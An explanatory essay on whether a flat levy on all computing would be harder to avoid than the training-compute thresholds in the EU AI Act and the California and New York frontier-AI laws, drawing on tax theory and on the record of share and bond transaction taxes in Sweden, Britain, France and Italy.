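# Uniform taxes on computing and thresholds on AI training runs: which is harder to avoid?

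## Training thresholds, compute taxes and the argument for a broad base

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly identify them by the amount of computing used to train them. The European Union, California and New York have each set a threshold, measured in arithmetic operations, above which a model's developer takes on additional duties. A fixed threshold is easy to write into a statute, but it gives a developer near it a reason to stop just below it, divide the work, or label part of the work as something else.

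A tax on computing could in principle work without a threshold. Economists have long argued that a small flat tax on every transaction gives nobody a reason to switch to an untaxed kind, because every kind is taxed. The AI equivalent is a compute levy, which would charge every use of computing at the same rate, regardless of user or purpose. Whether such a levy would be harder to avoid than a threshold depends on facts about chips, contracts and borders as much as on tax theory.

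### Compute, training and inference

Compute means the work that computer chips do, or the capacity to do it. The usual unit for an amount of it is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers on a chip. (Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, which is a speed. The legal thresholds concern the total, so a slow cluster that runs for a year and a fast one that runs for a month can arrive at the same figure.)

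Developers first use compute to train a model. During training, the model processes a large body of data while software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The data come in tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. Inference is the computing done later, each time the finished model answers a request.

A rule of thumb gives the size of a training run:

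training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the chips perform about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, put the training data of Llama 3, a model from the company Meta, at 15 trillion tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and that much data, the estimate is

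6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

On 16,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, the run would last about 65 days. The rule is rough and leaves out failed runs and experiments. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, it counts only those parameters. But it agrees with official figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI developers associates 10^23 FLOP with a one-billion-parameter model and a large dataset, and by the rule, that much compute would train such a model on about 17 trillion tokens.

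Inference needs only the first two operations per parameter, so the same 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. After about 45 trillion tokens, inference has used as much compute as training did. The thresholds now in law do not count the compute used to answer users.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The European threshold is the lowest of the three. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 includes the Digital Omnibus, a recent set of amendments that left this figure unchanged. The Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

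*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the market under its own name) to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the compute threshold or of learning that it will. The provider may argue in that notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also classify a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its FLOP count, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of other models in that class.

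*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, then requires providers to evaluate the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all. That status brings lighter duties: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

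Providers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says the office can demand information or access to a model, require measures against a risk, have a model withdrawn, and fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

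California set its compute threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers "frontier models", whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

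A developer that meets both tests must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. These larger developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

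California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same compute threshold and revenue test but takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and how much they must pay. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it at least every two years, and pay a share of the office's running costs. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Registration opened in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported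 the creation of an enforcement team the same month. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, which takes effect in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The first American threshold was federal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A notch, in economics, is a point at which a small increase in size causes a jump in tax or duties. The state laws create sharp notches. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under California's SB 53, and under New York's RAISE Act it will also avoid the charge for the regulator's costs, which is in effect a small tax with a threshold. The European notch is less sharp, because the Commission can include a model below the threshold and a provider can argue for excluding one above it. But European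 fines can be much larger. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

### From robot taxes to compute taxes

Proposals to tax compute grew out of an older debate about taxing robots. Scholars asked whether tax systems favour machines over workers, and how governments would replace the large share of revenue they raise from wages if wages began to shrink. This debate produced little legislation. South Korea's policy, which researchers have studied as the first "robot tax", actually concerned a tax credit for investment in automation.

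With AI, the discussion moved from taxing machines to taxing what the software consumes. *Will businesses be taxed for using AI?*, a guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, distinguishes three taxes. A robot tax targets the replacement of workers, a token tax applies to the tokens that AI providers bill to customers, and a FLOP tax applies to the volume of compute used to train or run AI. The FLOP tax is the closest to a compute levy, but it still applies only to AI.

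American politicians began to take the subject seriously in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) named two backers of a token tax: Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California. In June, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) named another backer, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, and reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax that large AI companies would pay in stock. Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity.

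None of these taxes is a flat levy on all computing. Steyer's campaign said his would spare consumers, Warren's would fall on electricity, and Sanders's on corporate equity. Each leaves out a good deal of computing, so the argument for a broad tax base does not apply to them.

A tax is appealing in Washington partly because it can be easier to pass. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while other bills often need a supermajority in the Senate. Support also doesn't divide neatly by party. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, opposes taxing AI, while Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, called the effort "not bad".

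People who want to tax AI have different aims. Many want revenue to retrain workers, endow a public fund or replace lost payroll taxes. A tax can also slow an activity down. A Pigouvian tax, for example, charges those who cause a harm so that they do less of it. Rounds objects to taxing AI because he expects this effect. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down", he says, adding that development would then go elsewhere. A tax can also help oversight. Faivre and Cen have in mind mainly the revenue, which could pay for auditors and technical staff whom regulators now struggle to hire. A government could also learn from tax returns who used how much compute, and when.

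These aims call for different rates. A tax meant to raise revenue works best when people go on computing much as before. A tax meant to slow AI succeeds only if they compute less, which also reduces its revenue. For oversight, the rate could be close to zero, provided that taxpayers file honest and complete returns. A threshold on training runs shares only the aim of oversight, so the two instruments compete most directly on how well they serve that aim.

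### Avoidance, evasion and their forms

Avoidance means legally rearranging activities to reduce a tax or regulatory duty. A developer that plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it to 9 × 10^25 has avoided California's rules. Evasion means reducing the tax or duty through concealment or false reporting, as when the developer performs all 1.1 × 10^26 operations but reports 9 × 10^25. Inspectors can catch evasion, but preventing avoidance usually requires a better rule.

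Relabelling means describing the same computation as a kind that the rule does not tax or count. A laboratory might record the last month of a training run as "testing". Splitting means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below a threshold, as when a company trains four specialist models of 3 × 10^25 operations each instead of one general model of 1.2 × 10^26. Shifting means moving the activity to hardware, owners or countries that the rule does not cover, for example by renting chips in a country with no compute tax.

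A developer could avoid a tax collected where its chips are located by moving them to another jurisdiction, but that alone would not exempt it from the EU's duties or RAISE. The EU's duties apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, and RAISE will cover frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates in New York.

All of these can be used for what economists call substitution, which means switching from a taxed or regulated activity to another that does much the same job. Under a training threshold, developers can substitute inference for training. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference at inference, by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. The figures are illustrative, and how far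 inference can replace training will vary with the task. A developer who makes this switch hides nothing and breaks no rule, but part of the work moves from computing that counts toward the threshold to computing that does not. A levy on both training and inference would still cover that work.

### The argument in seven premises

The argument that a flat levy is harder to avoid than a training threshold rests on seven premises. Premises 1 to 5 together would show that the levy is hard to avoid. Even if all five hold, the levy's drawbacks could outweigh its benefits if premise 6 fails, or it could be a sound tax with little bearing on AI safety if premise 7 fails.

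1. If all alternatives bear the same tax, nobody gains by switching. Suppose a developer can get the same result from $60 million of training or $70 million of inference. A 20% tax on training alone raises the first price to $72 million, and the developer switches. A 20% tax on both makes the prices $72 million and $84 million, and training remains the cheaper choice.

2. A proportional levy gives no gain from splitting. At a fixed rate per operation, ten runs of 2 × 10^25 operations owe exactly what one run of 2 × 10^26 owes. Under California's threshold the single run brings duties and the ten separate models bring none.

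3. A levy on all uses need not ask what the computation is for. Faivre and Cen raise the case of a search engine whose results indirectly supply training data for AI, and wonder whether its electricity counts as AI-related. The collector of a tax on AI would need an answer. The collector of a tax on all computing would charge the search engine either way.

4. Compute can be measured in one unit. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts this of tokens, and told Bloomberg Government that a tax is in trouble if nobody can identify its base. FLOP look firmer. Yet California's statute already has to speak of "integer or floating-point operations", because chips do arithmetic of more than one kind.

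5. No useful hardware lies outside the base. The tax base is everything on which a tax falls, and here it would have to take in rented and privately owned chips, at home and abroad. Squire Patton Boggs warn that without international coordination AI providers may move their heaviest computing to places with lower taxes.

6. Taxing every use costs society little. A levy on all computing falls on weather forecasts and hospital scans as well as on chatbots. Businesses also buy computing in order to make other things, so the charge can enter the price of a product several times over, which economists call cascading. Even of a tax on AI alone, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, another think tank, says that it would hurt innovation and competitiveness.

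7. The levy does the job the threshold was meant to do. Thresholds exist to single out a few developers and make them test their models, report incidents and guard against theft. A developer can pay a tax in full and do none of this. Faivre and Cen, who favour taxing AI, regard taxation as a complement to other forms of AI governance and not as a replacement for them. Anyone who wants the levy to stand in for the threshold has to explain how its price, its revenue or its records would bring about the same precautions.

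## Why a tax on everything should leave nothing to switch to

Suppose a developer can get the same result by two methods, A and B, and A is cheaper before tax. Call the prices p_A and p_B, and let a government tax the methods at rates t_A and t_B, each a fraction of the price. By moving from A to B the developer gains

gain = (t_A − t_B) × p_A − (1 + t_B) × (p_B − p_A).

The first term is the tax saved by moving to the lower rate. The second is the extra cost of the worse method, plus the tax on it. In the earlier example, where training costs $60 million and inference costs $70 million, a 20% tax on training alone makes the first term $12 million and the second $10 million, so switching saves $2 million. When the rates are equal, the first term is zero and switching only adds cost.

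A tax on everything at the same rate leaves nothing to switch to, whether that rate is 1% or 50%. People who favour broad taxes usually want low rates too, but the case for low rates is separate and concerns what a tax costs.

Premise 1 therefore holds if the tax is the same percentage of the price for all computing. A flat charge per FLOP might not meet that condition. Suppose the $60 million of training takes 4 × 10^25 operations, while the $70 million of inference takes only 2 × 10^25 because the chips spend more of their time waiting for data. A tax of $6 million per 10^25 FLOP adds $24 million to the cost of training and $12 million to the cost of inference. Training now costs $84 million and inference $82 million, so the developer switches to inference even though both are taxed at the same rate per FLOP.

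Equal rates also don't stop developers from avoiding the tax by computing less. Suppose a project is worth $65 million to a developer and costs $60 million without the tax but $72 million with it. The developer cancels the project and loses the $5 million it would have gained, and the government collects nothing. The developer might also replace some of the computing with more engineers or better data, which even a tax on all computing doesn't cover.

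### What a tax costs

Economists call the loss from abandoned projects like this one the deadweight loss of a tax. The usual approximation uses three quantities: B, spending on the taxed activity before the tax; t, the tax rate; and ε, the elasticity, which is the percentage by which the activity falls when its price rises by 1%.

The tax raises the price by t, so people give up purchases that used to cost ε × t × B. Some of those purchases were worth barely more than the old price, and their buyers lose almost nothing. Others were worth nearly the old price plus the tax. On average, buyers lose about t/2 for each dollar of spending they give up. Multiplying the two gives

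cost ≈ ½ × ε × t² × B.

This cost excludes the tax people pay, because the government can spend it. The approximation works best for small taxes. It assumes that sellers' costs stay the same and that the activity harms nobody else. If the activity does harm others, reducing it may be a benefit. Because the formula squares the rate, doubling the rate quadruples the cost, while doubling the base only doubles it. A government that needs a fixed sum therefore does better with a low rate on a large base.

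To see how much better, imagine a country that spends $500 billion a year on computing, $50 billion of it on training AI models, and wants to raise $5 billion. Revenue is t × B × (1 − ε × t), since the tax falls only on the activity that remains. These invented figures give:

| What the government taxes | Elasticity | Rate needed | Fall in activity | Cost beyond the revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
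| Training only, few substitutes | 0.5 | 10.6% | 5.3% | $139 million |
| Training only, easy substitutes | 2 | 13.8% | 27.6% | $955 million |
| All computing | 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.5% | $13 million |

If training and computing as a whole have the same elasticity, the narrow tax costs about eleven times as much as the broad one. But training probably has a higher elasticity, because developers can replace some of it with inference, and in that case the narrow tax costs about 76 times as much.

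Equal rates don't always distort people's choices the least, though. If officials knew which uses of computing people would hardly cut back, they could raise the same $5 billion with less distortion by taxing those uses more heavily. But they would then have to tell the uses apart, and every difference in rates would give somebody a reason to switch to a lower-taxed use or relabel their computing as one.

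### Governments partly choose how people respond

In a 2002 paper on income tax, Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk argued that a government partly chooses elasticities like those for developers in the table when it decides what to tax and how strictly to enforce the tax. Taxpayers who face a higher rate can work less, but they can also take their pay in a form taxed at a lower rate or spend more on things they can deduct. How easily they do so depends on the tax code.

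In their main model, each person has a fixed income and spreads it over many goods, some of which the government taxes. The elasticity of the tax base, or how strongly it responds to the tax, is 1 − γ, where γ is the share of spending that falls on taxed goods. (Strictly, this is the response to the share of each dollar that people keep after tax, once they have been compensated for being poorer.) If the tax covers 60% of spending, the elasticity is 0.4. At 95% it is 0.05, and if the tax covers everything, it is zero.

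The zero elasticity depends on the model's assumption that people cannot work less. They spend all of a fixed income, so they cannot avoid a tax on every good. But developers can do without computing, so the elasticity of a compute levy would fall as the base widened without reaching zero.

Slemrod and Kopczuk also assumed that each addition to the base makes a tax more expensive to administer, so at some point widening it further isn't worth the cost. They mentioned, but did not explore, the possibility that a base with no exclusions could be cheaper to administer than one with a few. Premise 3 gives some reason to think the same is true of computing.

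Some evidence fits their view. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut rates, widened the base and restricted tax shelters. Studies of that reform found larger taxpayer responses than studies of the 1990 and 1993 tax increases, as one would expect if the wider base had left people fewer ways to avoid the later increases. Differences in method may explain part of the gap. In a later tribute to Slemrod, Kopczuk still regarded interactions between tax bases as a weak point of this research.

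An elasticity that researchers measure under a narrow tax will therefore tend to overstate the response to a broad one.

### Feige's tax on every payment

The economist Edgar Feige, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took the idea of a broad tax base about as far as it can go. Feige (2000), in *Taxation for the 21st century*, proposed replacing income, sales, excise, capital gains, customs, gift and estate taxes with a single small flat tax on every transaction, which he called the Automated Payment Transaction (APT) tax. Feige (2005), in *Taxation for the 21st Century*, presented the plan to a presidential panel on tax reform, with figures for the United States in 2002.

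The tax base is every voluntary transaction that ends in a payment, including wages, groceries, houses, shares, bonds and foreign currency, with no exemptions or deductions. Feige put the total at $674 trillion, roughly a hundred times the base of the income tax. This figure is uncertain because it consists mainly of debits to bank accounts, which Feige had to project from earlier growth for the years after the Federal Reserve stopped reporting them in 1996.

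The federal, state and local taxes Feige wanted to replace brought in $1,821 billion. (He left social security contributions and property taxes in place.) Dividing this by the base gives a rate of 0.27% per transaction, half from each party, if people make as many payments as before. Feige also calculated that the rate would have to be 0.54% if half the volume disappeared and 0.90% if 70% did.

Banks would collect the tax at settlement, when the money changes hands. Each customer would have a second account linked to the first, and every payment into or out of the first would trigger a small transfer from the second to the government. Nobody would file a return. The government would see only the total tax paid, because with a single rate it would not need to know what each payment was for. Banks would also collect the tax on cash when customers withdrew or deposited it.

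At the 0.54% rate, a family that earns $80,000 and spends all of it would pay $432 a year, compared with about $20,000 under the existing system. Most of the tax revenue would come from financial markets. In *Starting Over*, Feige (2001) estimated that about 85% of all transactions are exchanges of financial instruments. He considered this an advantage because the rich make most of those exchanges, so a flat rate would weigh more heavily on them.

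Feige expected little switching for two reasons. The rate is so low that in most cases the tax would be smaller than the benefit of doing business in the usual way. Also, a person who moves from shares to bonds, or from cheques to cards, still makes a payment and so still owes the tax. He did expect some avoidance, and his list of likely distortions includes mergers between firms and their suppliers, longer holding periods for shares, substitutes for payment, and offshore tax havens.

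### Tobin's narrower tax

James Tobin had earlier proposed a flat tax on a single kind of transaction, for nearly the opposite purpose. In a 1978 speech, reprinted as *A Proposal for Monetary Reform* (Tobin, 2003), he recommended a uniform international tax on exchanging one currency for another. He thought that money moved between currencies too easily for governments to run their own economic policies, and he wanted to slow it down, or "throw some sand in the wheels".

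Tobin gives the example of a 1% tax. An investor who buys German marks and later returns to dollars pays it twice, or 2% in total. For a one-year investment to be worthwhile, the German interest rate must be two percentage points above the American rate. For a three-month investment, the gap in annual rates must be eight points. The tax therefore stops most people who would invest for weeks but hardly affects those who invest for decades. Tobin wanted the tax to reduce transactions, whereas Feige saw such a reduction as lost revenue.

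Tobin did not want to burden trade in goods, but he extended his tax to payments for foreign goods and services because he saw no other way "to prevent financial transactions disguised as trade". A tax on AI training alone would similarly invite people to relabel training as other computing. Tobin conceded that people would find ingenious ways to evade his tax, but argued that evasion also costs money, so the tax would still slow them down.

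### Would the base survive?

The main objection to Feige's tax is that even if every kind of payment is taxed, people can avoid the tax by making fewer payments. Banks can cancel out what they owe each other and pay only the difference, and traders can trade less. The total that Feige wants to tax is so large because much of it is the same money going back and forth, and a tax gives people a reason to stop sending it.

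The tax would add up quickly for overnight lenders. In *Transaction Tax*, a Congressional Research Service report, Shvedov (2004) calculates that a tax of 0.01% per transaction would cost them 5% a year. That corresponds to two payments, out and back, on each of about 250 business days. At Feige's 0.27%, the cost would be 135% a year, compared with 0.54% for a single year-long loan. Banks would surely lend for longer, and nearly all of the overnight payments would disappear from the tax base.

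Feige did allow for a fall in trading. He took an elasticity of 0.26 from a 1976 study of share trading. Large investors paid about 0.285% in trading costs in 1999, so an extra 0.135% would raise their costs by roughly half and reduce trading by about 13%. His rate of 0.54%, which is based on a 50% fall in trading, looks cautious by comparison. But Shvedov cites elasticity estimates of up to 1.7 and points out that the lowest one predates the deregulation of the industry. At an elasticity of 1.7, Feige's opening rate would already cut trading by about 80%. The government would then have to raise the rate, and trading would fall again.

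If all payments had the trading costs that Feige used and a constant elasticity of 1.7, no tax rate could raise more than about $1.2 trillion, a third less than he needed. This estimate is crude and could be too high or too low, because people would go on buying groceries, while currency traders, whose margins are tiny, would react far more strongly than investors in shares. Shvedov reports a ceiling of 0.00006% for a tax on currency trades that one country imposes alone. The decimal point is probably misplaced, since the revenue given fits a ceiling of 0.006%, but even that is 45 times lower than Feige's rate.

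Burman, Gale and colleagues later estimated, in *Financial Transaction Taxes in Theory and Practice*, that a relatively broad American tax on financial transactions could raise at most about 0.4% of GDP, or $75 billion in 2017, at a base rate of 0.34%. Feige's tax had to raise about a sixth of GDP, and he expected most of it to come from financial trades. His plan would also have abolished the taxes on capital gains and company profits, which might encourage trading, but it is hard to believe that this would close a gap of about forty to one.

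### 0.27% or 4.3%

Shvedov, writing for the Congressional Research Service, estimates that a tax to replace all federal receipts would have to be about 4.3% per transaction, about sixteen times Feige's rate.

Most of the difference comes from the base. Shvedov's base is $57.3 trillion and includes only retail payments, meaning non-cash payments by people, businesses and public bodies. Shvedov leaves out $671.9 trillion of large transfers, mainly between banks, on the grounds that many are overnight transactions that would probably not stay in the base. Feige's base is almost twelve times as large as Shvedov's. The revenue targets are closer, at $1,991 billion for Shvedov and $1,821 billion for Feige.

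The rest seems to be a mistake. Dividing $1,991 billion by $57.3 trillion gives 3.5%. Dividing it by $46.6 trillion gives the published 4.3%. That smaller total appears earlier in the same report and excludes cheques deposited at the bank they were drawn on.

Adding the large transfers back into Shvedov's base gives a rate of 0.27%, the same as Feige's. The two estimates are therefore close on how much money moves now, but differ on how much would still move after the tax. Feige's 0.27% is correct only if every large transfer continues, and the corrected 3.5% only if none do. Both also depend on retail payments holding steady. The true rate would lie somewhere between the two, or higher if retail payments also shrank.

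Nobody has settled the question since. In a presentation on taxing payments, Ekeland (2022) listed three open problems: the lack of data on wholesale payments, the lack of a model of how the whole economy would adjust, and the effect on lending between banks. One would need to resolve these to choose between 0.27% and 3.5%.

### Feige's reply

Feige answered in advance that his critics were using the wrong elasticities. Researchers had measured them in markets where traders had alternatives, and a tax on everything would remove many of those alternatives, so traders would respond less than the estimates implied. The Economic Policy Institute's *A financial transaction tax would help ensure Wall Street works for Main* similarly argues that existing estimates for financial taxes come from taxes that did little to stop people from moving between types of asset or between national exchanges.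 Slemrod and Kopczuk's model supports both arguments.

Taxing everything is a good reply to half of the objection. A trader who would have moved from taxed shares to untaxed bonds stays put when both bear the tax. But widening the tax base can't stop a bank from replacing 250 overnight loans with one annual loan, which does the same job with fewer payments.

A single rate on every payment may not treat substitutes equally. Shvedov notes that an investor can copy the returns of a share with a portfolio of derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the share's price. If the contracts cost less to buy than the share, a flat percentage tax on each payment favours the contracts. Pollin, Baker and Schaberg (2002), in *Securities Transaction Taxes for U.S. Financial Markets*, therefore start from 0.5% on shares and adjust the rate for other instruments. That treats substitutes more evenly, but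 someone would then have to know what each payment was for, which Feige promised a single rate would make unnecessary.

Feige also argued that critics must show that the new distortions would cost more than the $825 billion a year he expected to gain from scrapping the old system. That sum includes $325 billion of evaded tax, most of which stays with the evaders and isn't lost to the economy, so the figure critics have to beat is closer to $500 billion.

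The base of a compute levy should shrink less than that of Feige's tax, because the levy is small relative to the cost of computing. Making a payment costs almost nothing, so a tax on the amount paid can multiply that cost. Computing requires expensive chips and electricity, and a 1% levy on its price adds only 1% to the cost. Even with an elasticity of 1.7, the amount of computing would fall by only 1.7%, whereas the same elasticity eliminates four fifths of Feige's base. Some kinds of computing would fall more. Cryptocurrency miners, for example, often work on thin margins, so a small levy could cause many of them to close or move abroad.

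## What happened when governments taxed transactions

Governments have taxed trades in shares and bonds, and payments from bank accounts, often enough to show what people do when a tax leaves something out. No government has taxed every transaction, so no case fully tests premise 1. But the taxes varied widely in coverage, from a Swedish charge on the services of Swedish stockbrokers to a 1% tax in Ecuador on most money entering or leaving bank accounts. If the premise is right, people should have moved to whatever each tax left out, and the broader taxes should have kept more of their base.

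### Sweden taxes its brokers

Sweden introduced a tax on share trading in January 1984. The buyer and the seller each paid 0.5% of the price until July 1986, when the government doubled both charges. The law taxed the services of registered Swedish brokers. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) explains that foreigners could therefore avoid the tax easily. They generally paid nothing if they traded Swedish shares through a broker in London or New York.

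Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, studied the years 1980 to 1987 and found that much of the trading moved to London after Sweden increased its transaction tax in 1986. Campbell and Froot report that, for a group of large Swedish companies, 61% of share trading took place in Stockholm in 1988, 52% in 1991, and 56% in 1992, when the tax was gone. For Ericsson, the most heavily traded company, the figure was only 23% in 1989.

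These percentages don't show how much trading the tax drove away. They begin four years after the tax did, and the companies behind the averages vary from year to year. Some of the trading would have been in London anyway, since 44% was still abroad after the tax ended.

The tax rate foreigners actually paid is better evidence. A group of large American institutions owed 2% in tax for buying and later selling a Swedish share through Swedish brokers. They paid 1.36% on average in 1987 and only 0.26% by 1990, although the legal rate was the same. They traded Swedish shares about as much as before, but through other brokers or in other cities.

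Swedish investors had fewer options. To avoid the tax, they had to set up a residence or company abroad, and the government taxed the money they moved there at three times the rate for buying and selling a share. Campbell and Froot infer that Swedes mostly responded by trading less. Barr and Sellin, in *Throwing sand in the gears*, add that the move abroad became especially evident after Sweden lifted its capital controls, so the tax had kept some of its base only because those controls restricted moving money out of the country. They also cite an estimate that cutting the tax from 2% to 1% would increase trading by 50 to 70%. On those figures, the halved tax would have raised 75 to 85% as much revenue.

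### The collapse in bond trading

In January 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds, short-term bills and the derivatives based on them. The government did this partly to treat different kinds of securities more equally, a reason close to premise 1. It set eleven rates, from 0.0005% to 0.015% on each purchase or sale. The rates rose with the time left until a security matured, so that an investor would pay about the same tax on one long bond as on a series of short ones. Over five years, someone who kept buying 45-day bills would make about 40 purchases and pay about 0.02% in all, compared with 0.015% for a single five-year bond.

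These rates were much lower than those on shares, but trading fell much more. In the first week of the tax, according to Campbell and Froot, bond trading was about 85% below its average for the summer of 1987. Trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, fell about 98%, and options trading essentially disappeared. Trading in bills, which were taxed at the lowest rates, fell only about 20%. Money market turnover fell from 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989, according to Barr and Sellin. The Finance Ministry had expected this part of the tax to raise 1,500 million kronor a year, but it raised about 50 million.

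The comparison with 1987 spans a year and a half, during which other things changed. But a later starting point would miss part of the response, because much of the fall in futures trading came in anticipation of the tax. Trading picked up after the government abolished this part of the tax in April 1990, which is good evidence that the tax was the main cause of the fall.

Little of the trading went abroad, because traders had cheaper substitutes at home. They replaced futures with forward-rate agreements, private contracts that fix an interest rate in advance. By mid-1989 these agreements had the same expiry dates as the futures they replaced. Other investors turned to debentures, a kind of bond that the law did not tax, or to variable-rate notes, which they could trade with each other without a broker. The eleven rates kept the tax fairly even among the securities it covered, but this was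 of little use because traders could get almost the same result from contracts it didn't cover.

Sweden halved its tax on shares in January 1991 and abolished it that December.

### Britain taxes the share

Britain's stamp duty on shares is older than Sweden's tax and still exists. The buyer pays 0.5%, the rate since 1986. The duty applies when a share in a British company gets a new registered owner, so a buyer in New York owes the same as a buyer in London, whichever broker they use. The American institutions that paid little of the Swedish tax by 1990 paid close to the full British rate.

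The duty raised £830 million in the financial year 1992–93. Trading in British shares on the London exchange came to about £217 billion in 1992, so the government collected roughly 0.38% of the value traded. This was below the 0.5% rate because of exemptions, mainly for dealers who make a market in a share.

Investors can still avoid stamp duty by trading something other than the share, such as a depositary receipt. A bank issues these certificates against British shares it holds, and investors can trade them in the United States without registering a new owner. Britain partly discouraged this with a 1.5% charge when the shares are transferred into the bank's name. The charge is three times the ordinary rate, so three untaxed purchases offset it, and receipts therefore suit shares that change hands often. In the second half of 1992, such receipts made up 16% of all trading in British shares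 and receipts.

Derivatives are a second alternative for investors who don't need to own a share and only want to gain or lose with its price. Futures carry no duty, and options carry it only if the holder uses them to buy the shares. A contract for difference, in which one party pays the other the change in a share's price, also carries no duty because nobody has to register a new owner.

People can also trade less. Campbell and Froot note that the duty made up about half the cost of trading British shares, and that studies put the elasticity of trading with respect to its cost between 1 and 1.7. If those figures are right, Britain had between a third and a half of the trading it would have had without the duty. A simpler comparison suggests a smaller effect, since trading in London was 62% of the American level relative to the value of the companies. The two countries' markets differ in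 other ways, so neither estimate is very reliable.

Britain's tax survived partly by luck. In 1990 the government announced that it would abolish the duty once the stock exchange had a new electronic settlement system, but the project collapsed in 1993. Burman and colleagues reject the view that such taxes are unworkable, and count Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore among the financial centres that thrive with them. Capelle-Blancard and Persaud (2025), who want more countries to adopt these taxes, estimate in *Levies on Equity Transactions to Finance Climate Action* that taxes on share trading raise around $17 billion a year worldwide.

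### Could a government tax all the substitutes equally?

A single rate can favour derivatives over shares, which is why Pollin, Baker and Schaberg wanted to adjust the rate for each instrument. But Campbell and Froot argue that no set of rates can treat all instruments equally. An investor can imitate an option by repeatedly trading the share, or imitate the share by repeatedly trading options. The imitation gives nearly the same gains and losses as the original but involves a different number of transactions.

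Suppose options and shares are taxed at the same percentage of their price. An investor who wants protection against a fall in a share's price buys one option and pays little tax. Another investor, who uses options to imitate holding the share for a year, needs many trades and pays much more. Lowering the tax on options to help the second investor would make them even cheaper for the first. Futures are even harder to tax by price, because a new futures contract has a price of zero.

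For this reason, Campbell and Froot say, most countries tax the use of some resource rather than trying to tax transactions with the same result equally. Sweden taxed the use of brokers, and Britain taxed the use of the share register. A compute levy would also tax a resource, so developers who produce the same model by different methods could owe different amounts.

### France and Italy

France has taxed purchases of shares in its large companies since August 2012, initially at 0.2%. Italy followed in March 2013, with rates of 0.12% for trades on an exchange and 0.22% for other trades. Both countries adopted the British principle that whether tax is due depends on who issued the share, not where it is traded. France exempts shares in companies worth less than €1 billion, and Italy exempts shares in those worth less than €500 million.

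The exemptions let researchers compare trading in taxed and untaxed shares on the same exchange on the same day. If trading falls in both groups, the cause is probably something other than the tax. But when investors switch from taxed shares to untaxed ones, trading rises in the untaxed group, so the gap between the groups is larger than the overall loss of trading.

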